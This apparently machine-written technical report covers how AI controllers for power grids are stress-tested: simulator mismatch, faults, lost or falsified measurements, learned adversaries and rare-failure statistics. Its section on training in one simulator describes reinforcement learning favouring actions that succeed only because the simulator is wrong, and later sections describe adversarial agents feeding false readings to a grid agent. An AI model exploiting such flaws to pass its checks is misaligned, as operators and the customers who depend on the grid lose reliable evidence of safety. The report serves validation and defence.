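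The NERC standard MOD-026-2 took effect on 1 April 2026, but according to *MOD-026-2 Updates* (Perez, 2026), most of plant owners' duties become enforceable only in April 2029. After that, owners generally resubmit models every ten years unless the plant changes. If an owner changed a plant's response in November 2026, the standard would not require an updated model until April 2029, while ERCOT's own rules would require one within 30 days.

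The order also approved MOD-033-3, which requires planners to compare their model of the grid with its actual behaviour at least every 24 months. For a regional AI controller, this comparison may be more useful than the plant-by-plant checks, because it covers the grid the controller acts on.

### Training in one simulator and testing in another

Model error is a particular problem for controllers that are trained in a simulator. Reinforcement learning favours any action that earns a high reward there, including actions that work only because the simulator is wrong.

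This can happen in the slowed-down voltage loop, where each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5(1 + kX). A higher gain k leaves a smaller final error after a disturbance, so training for small errors raises the gain until the swings become too large. In a simulator with X = 0.15, training might arrive at k = 15, which gives a multiplier of about −0.63, and the swings die out. If the real reactance is 0.22, the multiplier is −1.15 and the voltage diverges. More tests in the original simulator would not reveal this, because they would all use the same wrong reactance.

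Testers should therefore use a simulator that the supplier did not train on. Different software helps if the error comes from the equations or numerical method, but not if both simulators take their settings from the same database. ERCOT requires a plant's models in three programs (PSS/E, TSAT and PSCAD) to match closely, and Rose lists mismatches among the top five reasons for rejecting a submission. This check catches a mistake in one model, but a wrong setting that the owner copied into all three would pass.

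For an AI controller, it would be better for a separate team to build the second simulator from site records and measured disturbances. The supplier should not have access to it, because repeatedly retraining the controller until it passes in the second simulator makes that simulator part of the training.

If the controller passes in one simulator and fails in the other, the pass depends on an assumption about the grid. Testers do not know from this result which simulator is right, but they can look for measurements that would show whether the assumption is correct.

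### Learning the gap from measurements

Another approach is to keep the existing simulator and learn a correction for it. Mukherjee and colleagues, at PNNL, trained neural networks to predict the difference between a simulated response and the response of the actual grid. Adding the prediction to the simulator's output gives the corrected result:

x_corrected = x_simulated + r_predicted

The researchers tested the idea on the IEEE 68-bus system, a standard research model with 68 connection points. The "actual" grid was a second simulation with different parameters. For example, droop could be 1% in the operator's model and 2.1% in the "actual" grid, the damping coefficient 0.15 and 0.05, and inertia 1.2 and 0.7. They applied sudden load changes at random places to generate 1,000 ten-second recordings for training.

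The best network, a transformer, reduced the overall error by 88%. The typical error in voltage fell from 1.4% of nominal to 0.14%, and the typical error in frequency from 0.065 Hz to 0.012 Hz. The team then changed the "actual" grid again and retrained parts of each network on only 50 new recordings. This time a different type of network did best, reducing the overall error by 85% but the frequency error by only 60%.

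These results show that a neural network can use load changes to learn the effect of wrong parameters, when the second grid is also a simulation. They do not cover faults or a protective function that is missing from the model. The method also needs a measurement of the first second of the real gap to predict the rest. Nobody has that measurement for a stress scenario that has never occurred, so the correction cannot be applied directly to most of the tests an AI controller would need.

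Pomarico and colleagues instead used AI agents to correct the model's parameters. An agent could run up to 15 simulations, compare each with a target response and change any setting in the model. The team tested this on a conventional generator and a battery plant. Only Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 reproduced all the target responses accurately, with a median R² above 0.995 in every test (1 is a perfect match). In the battery's voltage test, every other method scored below 0.8, including a genetic algorithm that could run 150 simulations.

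Calibration that needs few resources could help operators keep thousands of plant models up to date. But here too, the targets came from a simulation, and the agents already had the right model structure. The responses were also to small changes, such as a voltage setpoint falling to 97%. Several sets of parameters might reproduce the response to a small step equally well but give different results for a deep voltage sag.

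### Carrying model error into the result

Some error will remain whatever correction engineers apply. They can find out whether it matters by repeating each test with different plausible values for the uncertain parameters.

Suppose a line with a limit of 1,000 megawatts is carrying 1,080, and a congestion controller responds by discharging a battery at 200 megawatts. According to the model, each megawatt from the battery takes 0.45 megawatts off the line. The flow falls to 990, and the controller passes. But the true factor might be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.52, because it depends on the reactances of the surrounding lines and on which generators reduce their output. The battery might also deliver only 180 megawatts. The final flow on the line would then be:

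| Megawatts off the line per megawatt from the battery | Battery delivers 200 MW | Battery delivers 180 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 1,004 MW | 1,012 MW |
| 0.45 | 990 MW | 999 MW |
| 0.52 | 976 MW | 986 MW |

The controller passed the simulation by 10 megawatts, which is less than the uncertainty could change the result. Reporting the worst case (an overload of 12 megawatts) or the range (976 to 1,012 megawatts) would be more informative than reporting only 990. If the worst case is unacceptable, engineers can measure the uncertain factor more accurately or require the controller to leave a larger margin.

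If a simulator has 20 uncertain parameters, testing only a high and a low value of each means about a million combinations for every scenario. Testers can sample these combinations at random, but the sample may miss the worst case. The most dangerous value of a parameter can also lie between the extremes. For example, an oscillation may be largest at a middle value, where two parts of the grid swing at the same rate.

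Averaging the results over all the parameter values can be misleading. Suppose testers build ten equally plausible versions of a grid and run 1,000 scenarios on each. The controller never fails on nine of them and fails 200 times on the tenth. The average failure rate is 2%, but the real grid has only one set of parameters, so the controller will probably either be very reliable on it or fail in a fifth of the scenarios. Testers should report the failure rate for each version and look for what is different about the tenth.

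The ranges need to be based on evidence, such as differences between field settings and model files, like those NERC collected, or recordings of past disturbances. If a simulator's voltage predictions are typically wrong by 1.4% of nominal, as in the uncorrected 68-bus model, a simulated minimum of 95.5% is weak evidence that the real voltage would stay above 95%.

If a grid model leaves out a protective function, varying the model's parameters will not add it. Testers can partly make up for this by forcing the event that the function would cause. For example, they could rerun a fault scenario, trip the largest nearby solar plant even though nothing in the model would trip it, and check whether the controller still keeps the grid within its limits.

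## Stress tests with faults, lost communications and bad data

A stress scenario is a specified grid state and sequence of disturbances for testing a controller. Unlike in a standard type test, the controller runs in closed loop on a simulated network, and testers can disturb its measurements and commands as well as the grid.

### What a scenario has to specify

A scenario's description has to cover everything that could change the result, because two teams that run the same scenario should get the same result. The table gives such a description for a small invented network in which a town imports power over two identical lines, A and B. A controller can discharge a battery in the town to reduce the load on the lines.

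| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The town imports 140 megawatts, 70 on each line. The battery is idle and holds 80 megawatt-hours |
| Disturbance | Lightning strikes line A, and relays disconnect it permanently within 0.1 seconds |
| Timing | 8 seconds into a 60-second run |
| What the controller receives | Every second: the flow on line B, the total import, and whether line A's breaker is open or closed |
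| Limits that define failure | Any customer loses supply, or line B carries more than 100 megawatts after second 30 |
| Conventional controller | A fixed scheme that discharges 40 megawatts when line A's breaker status changes to "open" |

The starting state alone can determine whether a controller passes. If the town imports only 90 megawatts, line B can carry all of it, so even a controller that does nothing passes.

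Testers can derive the limits from the settings of protective equipment. Maiti and Dey (2024), in *Smart Grid Security*, list common settings for a 60 Hz grid. Automatic equipment disconnects 5% of demand at 59.3 Hz and 15% at 58.9 Hz. Generators trip after two seconds at 58.0 Hz and immediately at 57.5 Hz. Maiti and Dey treat any frequency within 0.5 Hz of nominal as safe, so a test limit of 59.5 Hz leaves a margin of 0.2 Hz before customers lose supply.

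### Running a conventional controller on the same case

Testers can learn little from a controller's failure unless they know whether another controller would have passed the same test. *Data-Driven Predictive Control for Wide-Area Power Oscillation Damping* (2026) tested controllers that damp slow swings of power between regions. It made the task harder by switching off more and more of the grid's power system stabilisers, the conventional devices that damp such swings at individual generators. The new controllers kept the grid stable with half of the stabilisers off, but every controller, including the industry standard, failed with 75% off.

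Researchers can also choose a scenario that favours their own controller. *Offset-free Data-Driven Predictive Control for Grid-Connected Power Converters in Weak Grid Faults* (2025) describes a controller that predicts a converter's behaviour from recorded data. In one simulated fault, grid voltage fell to 96% of nominal and the grid's reactance jumped to 0.1819 per unit. The conventional controller quickly became unstable, while the data-driven one oscillated but recovered once the fault cleared. The researchers had picked 0.1819 because it made the conventional controller oscillate. The result shows that the new controller copes better with this fault, but not which controller would fail more often across the range of faults a converter will meet.

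Comparing only the total number of failures can hide new ones. Suppose a utility's existing conventional controller fails 15 of 1,000 scenarios and a learned one fails 12, but only two of the failures are the same. The learned controller fails fewer scenarios overall, but it fails ten that the existing controller handles. To find those ten, testers have to run both controllers on identical cases, including the same random changes in load and weather.

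In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026) used such pairs to isolate the effect of poor information. They trained controllers by reinforcement learning, froze them, and ran each on the same simulated events with three versions of the load data: uncorrected estimates, estimates corrected by a statistical filter, and the true loads. Correcting the estimates improved the controllers' results, and the benefit was larger when the loads were more uncertain than in training. A simple rule-based controller also benefited, but it was tested in a separate experiment, so the study does not show whether the learned controllers outperformed it. The simulator modelled a simplified transmission network and ignored voltage and reactive power.

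### Faults

Faults vary in type, place and duration. Most are short circuits between one phase and the ground. A short circuit across all three phases is rarer and usually the most severe. A fault near a power station affects its generators more than a fault at the far end of a long line.

Duration matters more than one might expect. Consider a generator at full output whose rotating mass stores four seconds' worth of that output. If a nearby fault stops it from delivering any power, the swing equation gives an acceleration of 60 / (2 × 4), or 7.5 Hz per second. The angle by which it runs ahead of the rest of the grid, in degrees, is then

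δ = ½ × 360 × 7.5 × t² = 1,350 t²

If relays clear the fault in 0.1 seconds, the generator's rotor angle increases by 13.5 degrees. If a breaker sticks and backup protection takes 0.25 seconds to clear the fault, the angle increases by 84 degrees and the generator may lose synchronism. Backup protection also opens neighbouring breakers, which disconnects healthy equipment when the grid is under the most strain.

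Even a tiny network produces many test cases. The IEEE 9-bus system, a research model much smaller than the 68-bus one, has only six transmission lines. Combining four fault types at three places on each line with three clearing times and three levels of grid strength gives 648 scenarios, all from one starting state.

Most controllers should do very little during a fault. Relays will clear it before a dispatch or congestion controller could help, and measurements taken during the fault can be badly wrong, as the Blue Cut inverters' false frequency readings were. A fast inverter controller has to ride through the fault. A slower controller should discard the readings, wait for the fault to clear and check which lines are still in service before it acts, because the same action may now have a different effect. Testers can check whether a controller reacts too much by recording how far its output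 moves during the fault.

### Reinforcement learning against a Lyapunov-based design

In *Wide-Area Feedback Control for Renewables-Heavy Power Systems*, Nadeem, Bahavarnia and Taha (2025) compared a controller trained by reinforcement learning with a strong conventional one. Both adjust the setpoints of power plants to damp swings after a disturbance. The team calculated the conventional controller from a mathematical model of the grid using Lyapunov theory, in which an engineer finds an energy-like quantity that must keep falling until the system settles.

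The team simulated the IEEE 9-bus and 39-bus systems in MATLAB, with wind and solar supplying 63% and 67% of the power. They changed demand suddenly and, in some runs, also cut sunlight at some solar plants by 10%. Converted to hertz, the frequency deviations were:

| System and disturbance | Existing controls only | With Lyapunov-based controller | With learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus, demand up 70% | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
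| 9-bus, demand down 50% | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 9-bus, demand up 60%, less sunlight | 1.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 39-bus, demand up 0.3% | 0.16 | 0.0008 | 0.0011 |
| 39-bus, demand down 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| 39-bus, demand up 4%, less sunlight | 0.47 | 0.011 | 0.013 |

Both controllers did far better than the existing controls alone. The learned controller did slightly better than the Lyapunov-based design in one comparison, equally well in one and slightly worse in four. Training it took 6.3 hours for the 9-bus system and 8.3 hours for the 39-bus system, while computing the Lyapunov-based controller took 2.2 and 53 seconds. The Lyapunov-based design has a stability guarantee, which depends on an accurate model of the grid. The learned controller needs no such model in principle, but here the team trained and tested it on the same simulated grid.

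Some of these disturbances were mild. Demand on the 39-bus system was about 1,980 megawatts, so 0.1% of that is only about 2 megawatts. The team simulated one short circuit, on a line of the 9-bus system. Breakers cleared it after 50 milliseconds at the near end and 200 at the far end, and both controllers damped the swings that followed. The team did not test delays or attacks, and both controllers received complete and accurate data on the grid's state.

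### Agents that face a simulated opponent

Some researchers replace the fixed list of faults with an opponent, a program that attacks the simulated grid during a run, usually by disconnecting lines. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports results for agents that reconfigure substations on a 14-bus grid. In one set of tests with an active opponent, the agents completed no episodes and survived only about 5% of the time steps. Without a conventional controller for comparison, or at least a run with no control actions, it is unclear how much of the failure was due to weak agents and how much to an opponent that no controller could have withstood.

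Agents can also train against an opponent. In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025), this lowered rewards during training but made five repeated training runs more alike. The researchers interpret the smaller spread as a sign of more robust agents, but it is weak evidence because five similar agents can share a weakness.

### Late, missing and repeated messages

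A communication scenario changes what the controller receives while leaving the grid alone. *An AI-Enabled Hybrid Cyber-Physical Framework for Adaptive Control in Smart Grids* (2025) combines several disturbances in one formula:

received_k = s_(k−τ) + a + v, if the message arrives

received_k = s_(k−1), if it does not

Here s stands for the true measurements, k for the time step, τ for the delay in steps, v for random noise and a for any deliberate falsification. The second line understates how old the data become in a long outage. If ten messages in a row go missing, the formula still supplies a value only one step old. *Communication-aware Wide-Area Damping Control using Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a more realistic rule, in which the controller keeps the last value it received, so after ten missing messages that value is ten steps old.

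A delay matters more when the controller is correcting something that changes faster. A damping controller pushes against a swing, and a delay of T seconds shifts each push by 360 × f × T degrees, where f is the swing's frequency. The remaining damping is roughly proportional to the cosine of this angle. For a swing of 0.53 Hz, a delay of 0.1 seconds shifts the push by 19 degrees and leaves about 95% of the damping. For a local swing of 1.45 Hz, the same delay shifts it by 52 degrees and leaves only about 60%. Beyond 90 degrees, the controller strengthens the swing instead of damping it.

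Kwon and colleagues tested learned damping controllers on a simulated 68-bus system with delays of up to 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10 seconds, running 100 scenarios for each limit. They trained one version to minimise the average value of a cost function and another to limit its variation as well. The second had a slightly higher average but a much lower worst case, which is usually the better trade-off for a safety test. It also did better than the first when the simulation dropped between 2.5% and 10% of messages, and when one to three lines were out of service.

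Kwon and colleagues compared the learned controller with conventional delay compensators, which estimate the delay of each message and correct for it. In the worst case with delays of up to 0.10 seconds, the learned controller kept frequency steadier than compensators whose delay estimates were wrong by up to 15% or 30%. The comparison did not include a compensator with accurate estimates, so it shows an advantage only over compensators with errors of this size, which may or may not be realistic.

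Their message losses were also mild. The controller received a reading every 0.01 seconds, and each reading had the same independent chance of being lost. At a 5% loss rate, the chance of losing ten particular readings in a row is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion, so the test almost never produced a gap of even a tenth of a second. A cut cable stops every message on that link for hours. Testers therefore need separate scenarios for scattered losses and for the loss of a whole link.

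Repeated messages cause trouble when a command asks for a change in output. If a battery receives "raise output by 10 megawatts" twice, it raises output by 20. Repeating "set output to 40 megawatts" is harmless, although an old copy that arrives late can still undo a newer command. Sequence numbers and time stamps let the device reject duplicate and late commands, and testers should check that it does.

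### How long a controller can hold its last action

When readings stop, the simplest safe behaviour is to hold the last action, but only for a limited time. If a line is 15 megawatts below its limit and passing clouds can raise the flow by 3 megawatts per second, the flow could reach the limit in five seconds, so the controller should not rely on the last reading for longer than that. It should then restrict its actions, for example by making only changes that would be safe at any plausible flow. If the link stays down, it should hand over to a simpler controller or an operator. Equipment that stops receiving commands needs its own rule, since a battery that keeps discharging at its last setpoint will eventually run empty.

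This calculation covers gradual changes but not faults, which can double the flow on a line instantly. It also requires the controller to detect that a reading is old. Some systems pass on the last value without its time stamp, so the grid appears very steady to the controller.

Losing communications has less effect on a controller that can work from local measurements. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) compares learned voltage controllers with no, partial and full communication. On a model of a university microgrid in San Diego, results improved with more communication and came closer to those of an optimiser. These controllers were trained separately, so a stress test would also have to cut the link during a run and measure how a single controller handles going from full information to none.

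### Noise, bias and wrong grid data

Researchers often simulate bad data by adding random noise to the measurements. Noise is the easiest kind of bad data to tolerate, because it pushes readings both up and down and its effects partly cancel. A biased sensor is always wrong in the same direction. If the meter on a line reads 5% low and the controller aims for 100 megawatts, the line settles at about 105.

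*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) tested a controller with both noise and a lasting error. The tests used the layout of a real low-voltage grid in northern Germany with simulated future demand, and calculated steady-state power flow for each quarter-hour of a year. The controller could reduce solar output, car charging and heat pump use, but could measure and control only 10% of the connection points. A separate classifier first determined whether there was a problem to solve.

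The controller reduced the total size of the limit violations by 98.9% with accurate data, and by 98.8% with noise at the level the meters' manufacturer specifies. The team then trained the system on a copy of the grid with errors, typically about 5%, in the resistance and other properties of each line. When tested on the correct grid, this version reduced the total size of the violations by 79.6%. A violation remained in 301 of the 726 cases that began with one, compared with 60 for the version trained on correct data. The classifier missed 9.2% of violations, up from 0.3%.

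The reference was a conventional optimiser with complete and correct information. With accurate data, the learned controller did not beat the optimiser, as it curtailed more power, though less than twice as much. The comparison is weak evidence about which would work better in practice, because the optimiser had measurements from the whole grid and the learned controller had a tenth of them.

### Frozen readings and false ones

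Real measurements fluctuate constantly, so a power reading that is identical for 30 seconds is suspicious. Breaker status may stay the same for months, so controllers have to check it against other data, such as whether current is flowing through a breaker that is reported as open.

Control systems compare readings with each other using the equations of the network. If 100 megawatts enter a substation on one line, and the meters on the two lines leaving it read 57 and 40, 3 megawatts are missing. The system flags the readings if the gap exceeds a tolerance, which has to be wide enough to allow for ordinary meter error, so a small bias can go unnoticed. A much larger falsification can also go unnoticed if someone alters several readings so that they still agree.

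Maiti and Dey argue that many detectors are easy to evade because they monitor only frequency. Their detector compares 19 quantities at each generator with the values a model predicts. They also trained a neural network to trigger existing protection, such as disconnecting some load, earlier than its fixed thresholds would. They tested it on simulated 14-, 37- and 39-bus grids with hardware in the loop, and report that it countered known attacks that conventional protection does not stop. They had trained the network on the same types of attack, so these tests do not show how it would respond to an unfamiliar one.

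When two readings conflict and the controller cannot determine which is right, it should choose an action that is safe in either case. If one meter puts the flow on a line at 85 megawatts and another at 105, the controller should act on 105, even though this uses some battery energy. If no such action exists, it should stop making large changes and hand over control. A test for bad data should record whether the controller detected the problem as well as whether the grid stayed within its limits, because a controller that accepted a false reading may have passed by luck.

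### Measuring robustness and resilience

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust but does not specify how to measure robustness. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) proposes measures for agents that relieve overloaded lines. For robustness, it compares runs with and without disturbed inputs and records how long the grid survives, how much reward the agent loses, how many of its actions change and how different the new actions are. For resilience, it measures how far performance falls, how long it takes to reach its lowest point and how long it takes to recover.

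They tried the measures on an existing learned agent in Grid2Op, an open-source grid simulator, using a 14-bus network. Results are averages over 35 runs of up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or 28 days. Only the agent's inputs were wrong, and the simulated grid itself was undisturbed. The team used three kinds of disturbance:

| Disturbance to the agent's inputs | Survival time compared with undisturbed runs | Actions changed per 1,000 steps |
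|---|---|---|
| Random missing or wrong readings lasting 30 minutes on average, with a 20% chance of a new one at each step | About 95% | 6 |
| Small calculated changes at every step, up to 10% of each reading | Over 90% | 2 |
| A second program that learned when and how to interfere | Under 30% | 53 |

The same agent looks dependable under random errors but fragile when a learned adversary chooses them, because the adversary finds the moments when a false reading does the most harm, and random errors rarely coincide with those moments. Some of the damage may be avoidable. The adversary could replace readings with zero or a very large number, and an ordinary plausibility check would catch many of those.

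The resilience measures can mislead on their own, so testers have to report survival alongside recovery. Runs against the learned adversary ended in grid failure much sooner than runs under the mildest random errors, even though the agent suffered fewer drops in performance per 1,000 steps (0.38 compared with 0.64).

Tjhay and colleagues did not run a conventional controller, so their results don't show whether one would have lasted longer. They also don't say what score should count as a pass. They intend the agent to advise a dispatcher, who might reject some of the bad recommendations, but the simulation did not include one.

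### Three harmless disturbances that cause a blackout together

Testing disturbances one at a time can miss the worst case, as the town with two lines shows. A relay trips line B after it carries more than 120 megawatts for 10 seconds. The controller is meant to keep line B at or below 100 megawatts, and the battery can change its output by 10 megawatts per second.

The controller normally reads the flow on line B from a meter. If the link to that meter fails, the controller estimates the flow by dividing the total import by the number of lines in service, which it takes from the breaker status. This design is sensible because it gives the controller a second way to find the flow.

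Now consider three disturbances:

- Lightning disconnects line A at second 8.
- The link to line B's meter fails at second 5.
- The contact that reports line A's breaker status has stuck at "closed" before the run begins.

If the lightning strikes but nothing else goes wrong, the meter shows 140 megawatts on line B and the controller discharges the battery. If only the link fails, the estimate is 140 / 2 = 70 megawatts, which is correct. If only the contact sticks, it has no effect, because the breaker is closed.

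Any two of these faults together are also harmless. If lightning strikes and the link fails, the breaker status correctly changes to "open" and the estimate becomes 140 / 1 = 140. If lightning strikes and the contact sticks, the meter still shows 140. If the link fails and the contact sticks, both lines are in service, so the estimate of 70 is correct.

With all three, the controller divides by two when only one line is left:

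| Second | Event | Line B with lightning only | Controller's estimate with all three | Line B with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Contact already stuck | 70 MW | 70 MW (from the meter) | 70 MW |
| 5 | Link to the meter fails | 70 MW | 70 MW | 70 MW |
| 8 | Line A trips | 140 MW | 70 MW | 140 MW |
| 9 | Controller's next reading | 140 MW | 70 MW | 140 MW |
| 10 | | 130 MW | 70 MW | 140 MW |
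| 11 | | 120 MW | 70 MW | 140 MW |
| 12 | | 110 MW | 70 MW | 140 MW |
| 13 | | 100 MW | 70 MW | 140 MW |
| 18 | Relay timer on line B runs out | 100 MW | | Line B trips, and the town loses its supply |

No plausibility check would catch the error, because a total import of 140 megawatts is exactly what two lines with 70 each would carry.

The conventional scheme, which waits for line A's breaker status to change to "open", also fails this case. Unlike the adaptive controller, it fails the paired lightning and stuck-contact test too. The adaptive controller therefore does better in these tests, but it can still black out the town.

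Holding the last action would not have helped, because the battery was idle when the link failed and would have stayed idle while line B overloaded. The same rule is safe if the link fails at second 14, when the battery is already discharging at 40 megawatts and the import has fallen to 100. The estimate would then be dangerous, because at 100 / 2 = 50 megawatts per line, both lines would appear to have plenty of room and it would seem safe to stop the battery.

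Reducing the import as soon as the meter's link fails works in both orders of events. The controller discharges the battery until the town imports no more than 100 megawatts, which line B can carry alone. In the original sequence, the import is down to 110 megawatts when the lightning strikes at second 8 and to 100 a second later, so the relay's timer never starts. In effect, the controller returns to the N-1 rule whenever it cannot measure the line it is protecting. The battery can sustain this reduction for two hours, which gives operators time to find another solution.

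An engineer can find this flaw by reading the controller's logic, but if a neural network had learned a similar flaw, testers would have to run this combination to find it. A list of 20 disturbances contains 1,140 combinations of three, and ten possible start times for each disturbance bring the total to over a million cases. Testers therefore need an automated way to search for the dangerous ones.

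### A learned reactor governor under eight scenarios

Ibrahim and Lim (2025), in *A Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable Explainable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control*, designed a stress test for regulators. They tested governors, which adjust the steam valve of a nuclear power plant so that its output follows demand. They compared a governor trained by reinforcement learning with a PID controller, the standard type in industry, and a fuzzy-logic controller, which applies a table of if-then rules. An optimisation program had tuned both conventional controllers, which made them strong baselines.

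Each controller ran once through eight fixed 600-second scenarios on a simulated 600-megawatt plant. In the sudden-load scenario, demand rises by 24 megawatts at second 60. To pass, a controller had to spend no time outside the safety limits, keep the turbine's overspeed at or below 5%, score at least 0.90 for following demand and keep the severity of its swings below a set limit. A controller that failed any of these criteria in any scenario failed the whole test. The pass criteria were on record before the runs. Because nothing was random, a regulator could rerun the test and get identical results.

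Ibrahim and Lim conclude that the learned governor passed everything while the conventional ones failed some of the most severe scenarios. Their evidence is inconsistent. One part of the paper describes failures by both conventional controllers, but another, covering repeated runs at two power levels, describes the pass and fail results as uniform. In a slide presentation on the work, *Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control*, Ibrahim says that the fuzzy controller failed three of the eight scenarios and that the PID controller merely performed worse under sensor noise and a grid fault. In the repeated runs, the learned governor's average overall score was about 0.95 at full power but 0.78 at 80% power, below the paper's minimum of 0.90.

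The scenarios were also milder than their names suggest. In the "cascading fault", demand rises for 90 seconds and later falls for 60, with no short circuit. The simulated sensor noise never exceeds 0.005 Hz. The frequency limit is 49 Hz on a 60 Hz grid, far below the 57.5 Hz at which generators in Maiti and Dey's list trip immediately. The lowest frequencies in the repeated runs were typically around 58.9 Hz and never reached this limit. The learned governor had trained on several of the disturbances, and the optimisation program had also tuned the conventional controllers on a fixed set of scenarios.

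The simulator left out two things that affect a governor's performance. Ibrahim and Lim set the effect of temperature on the nuclear reaction to zero, although rising temperature reduces power in a real reactor of this type. They also connected the plant to an "infinite bus", a grid so large that no single plant can change its frequency. They plan to add networked grids, lost sensors, stuck valves and real control hardware. For now, the fixed limits and repeatable runs are more useful to a regulator than the governor's results.

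### Tests on a physical grid

All of these experiments ran on simulated grids. Idaho National Laboratory has a full-scale test grid that operates at up to 138 kilovolts, and in 2025 it launched a programme called Testing for AI Grid Resilience to test AI on it (Huffman, 2025, *TAIGR*). At the programme's first workshop, many suppliers acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of the AI tools they wanted to sell. Participation is voluntary, and working groups of utilities, suppliers and researchers are to develop the test procedures.

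## Finding rare failures and estimating their probability

A dependable controller fails so rarely that testers may run thousands of stress scenarios without seeing a failure. They can still use those results to put an upper bound on the failure probability, which is the chance that a scenario drawn from a stated distribution ends in a breach of a stated limit. Showing that this probability is very small takes more runs than many simulators can complete, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer.

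### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a controller fails in each scenario with probability p, and testers draw n scenarios independently. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean record would be very unlikely, so testers can rule out every value of p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The largest value that remains is the 95% upper bound, which solves

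(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table gives the number of runs for several targets, at one minute per run on one machine:

| Failure probability to rule out | Runs needed, all without a failure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 21 days |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 5.7 years |

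A hundred machines would cut the last figure to three weeks. This is feasible with the faster simulators, but much harder with detailed EMT simulation or hardware-in-the-loop tests.

A single failure raises the upper bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so testers who allow one failure need about 47,000 runs to show a failure probability below 1 in 10,000. They have to set the number of runs and permitted failures in advance. Otherwise they could keep adding runs until the bound fell below the target, which would give a bad controller many chances to pass. If the supplier repairs the controller after a failure, the count restarts at zero because the earlier runs tested a different controller.

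Measuring a failure probability takes more runs than showing that it lies below a limit. The typical relative error of the measurement is about 1/√(np), where n is the number of runs and p is the true probability, so getting the error down to 10% requires observing about 100 failures. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, that takes about a million runs.

The formulas also require independent scenarios. A controller that acts every 15 seconds makes 5,760 decisions in a simulated day, but the day counts as one scenario because all those decisions share the same weather and the same set of lines.

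The acceptable failure probability depends on how often such scenarios occur. If 200 controllers each face one comparable disturbance a week, they face 10,400 a year in total, and a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per disturbance means about one failure a year.

### Finding a failure is a different task

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the overall probability of failure. Engineers repairing a controller mainly need the first two, but a certifier deciding whether it is safe enough also needs the third.

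A program that searches for failures can find one much sooner than random sampling would. But the share of its runs that end in failure reflects how well it searches and has little to do with how often the controller would fail in service. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that such searches can handle much larger systems than mathematical proofs can, but generally cannot prove that no failure exists.

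### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues developed a search for the most likely path to a failure. They wanted likely paths because almost any system fails if the disturbances are extreme enough. The search repeats a simple loop, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out:

1. A search program chooses the next disturbance, such as a lost message or a line trip.
2. The simulator applies it, the controller under test responds, and the simulation moves on by one step.
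3. The simulator returns the probability of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The program receives a reward that is higher for likely disturbances and for reaching a failure.

The program is trained on these rewards by reinforcement learning, so over many runs it moves towards sequences that are both damaging and plausible. It does not need access to the controller's internal workings. One version needs only control over the simulator's random numbers, without access to the simulator's state.

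In the town with two lines, the adaptive controller failed when line A tripped, the link to line B's meter was down and the breaker contact had stuck. Suppose that in any one run each line has a 1 in 1,000 chance of tripping, the link has a 1 in 200 chance of failing, and the contact has a 1 in 500 chance of being stuck. If these events are independent, the three faults that defeated the controller coincide once in 100 million runs. Both lines trip together once in a million runs, so the search would return that more likely case instead. No controller could prevent the resulting blackout, because the battery would need 14 seconds to replace 140 megawatts. Testers therefore have to exclude cases that no controller could handle, or the search will keep returning them.

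Lee and colleagues offer another remedy, in which the program runs two systems side by side and searches for cases where the new one fails and the old one does not. In the town, this would leave the loss of both lines out of the results. It would also leave out the three-part failure, because the search misses any weakness that the new controller shares with the conventional scheme.

The probabilities matter as much as the search. If the communication cable runs along line A's towers, one lightning strike could disable both the line and the cable. Suppose a quarter of the strikes that trip line A also cut the cable. The three-part failure then has a probability of 1 in 2 million, 50 times higher than before, and a search that assumes independence would greatly underestimate it.

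Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They searched simulated encounters between two or three aircraft for the most likely near-collisions, compared ACAS X with its predecessor, and reported the cases to the development team. A certifier can add up the probabilities of the failures that a search finds to get a lower bound on the controller's probability of failure, but the search may have missed any number of other failures.

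### Importance sampling

Testers can also draw dangerous scenarios more often than they would occur and then correct for having done so. In importance sampling, they draw N scenarios from a distribution q that favours dangerous conditions and calculate

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x_k) × p(x_k) / q(x_k)

Here f is 1 if scenario x_k ends in failure and 0 otherwise, p(x_k) is the scenario's probability under realistic conditions, and q(x_k) is its probability under the testers' sampling. The ratio p/q is the scenario's weight. If testers draw a failure scenario 500 times as often as it would occur under realistic conditions, each draw counts as 1/500 of a failure.

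For example, suppose a breaker sticks in 1 of every 1,000 faults, and the controller fails in 10% of those cases and in no others. The true failure probability is 1 in 10,000. In 2,000 ordinary runs, testers would expect only two stuck breakers and would probably see no failure. If they make the breaker stick in half of the runs, they get about 1,000 stuck breakers and 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The typical error is about 10% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about a million runs to be as accurate.

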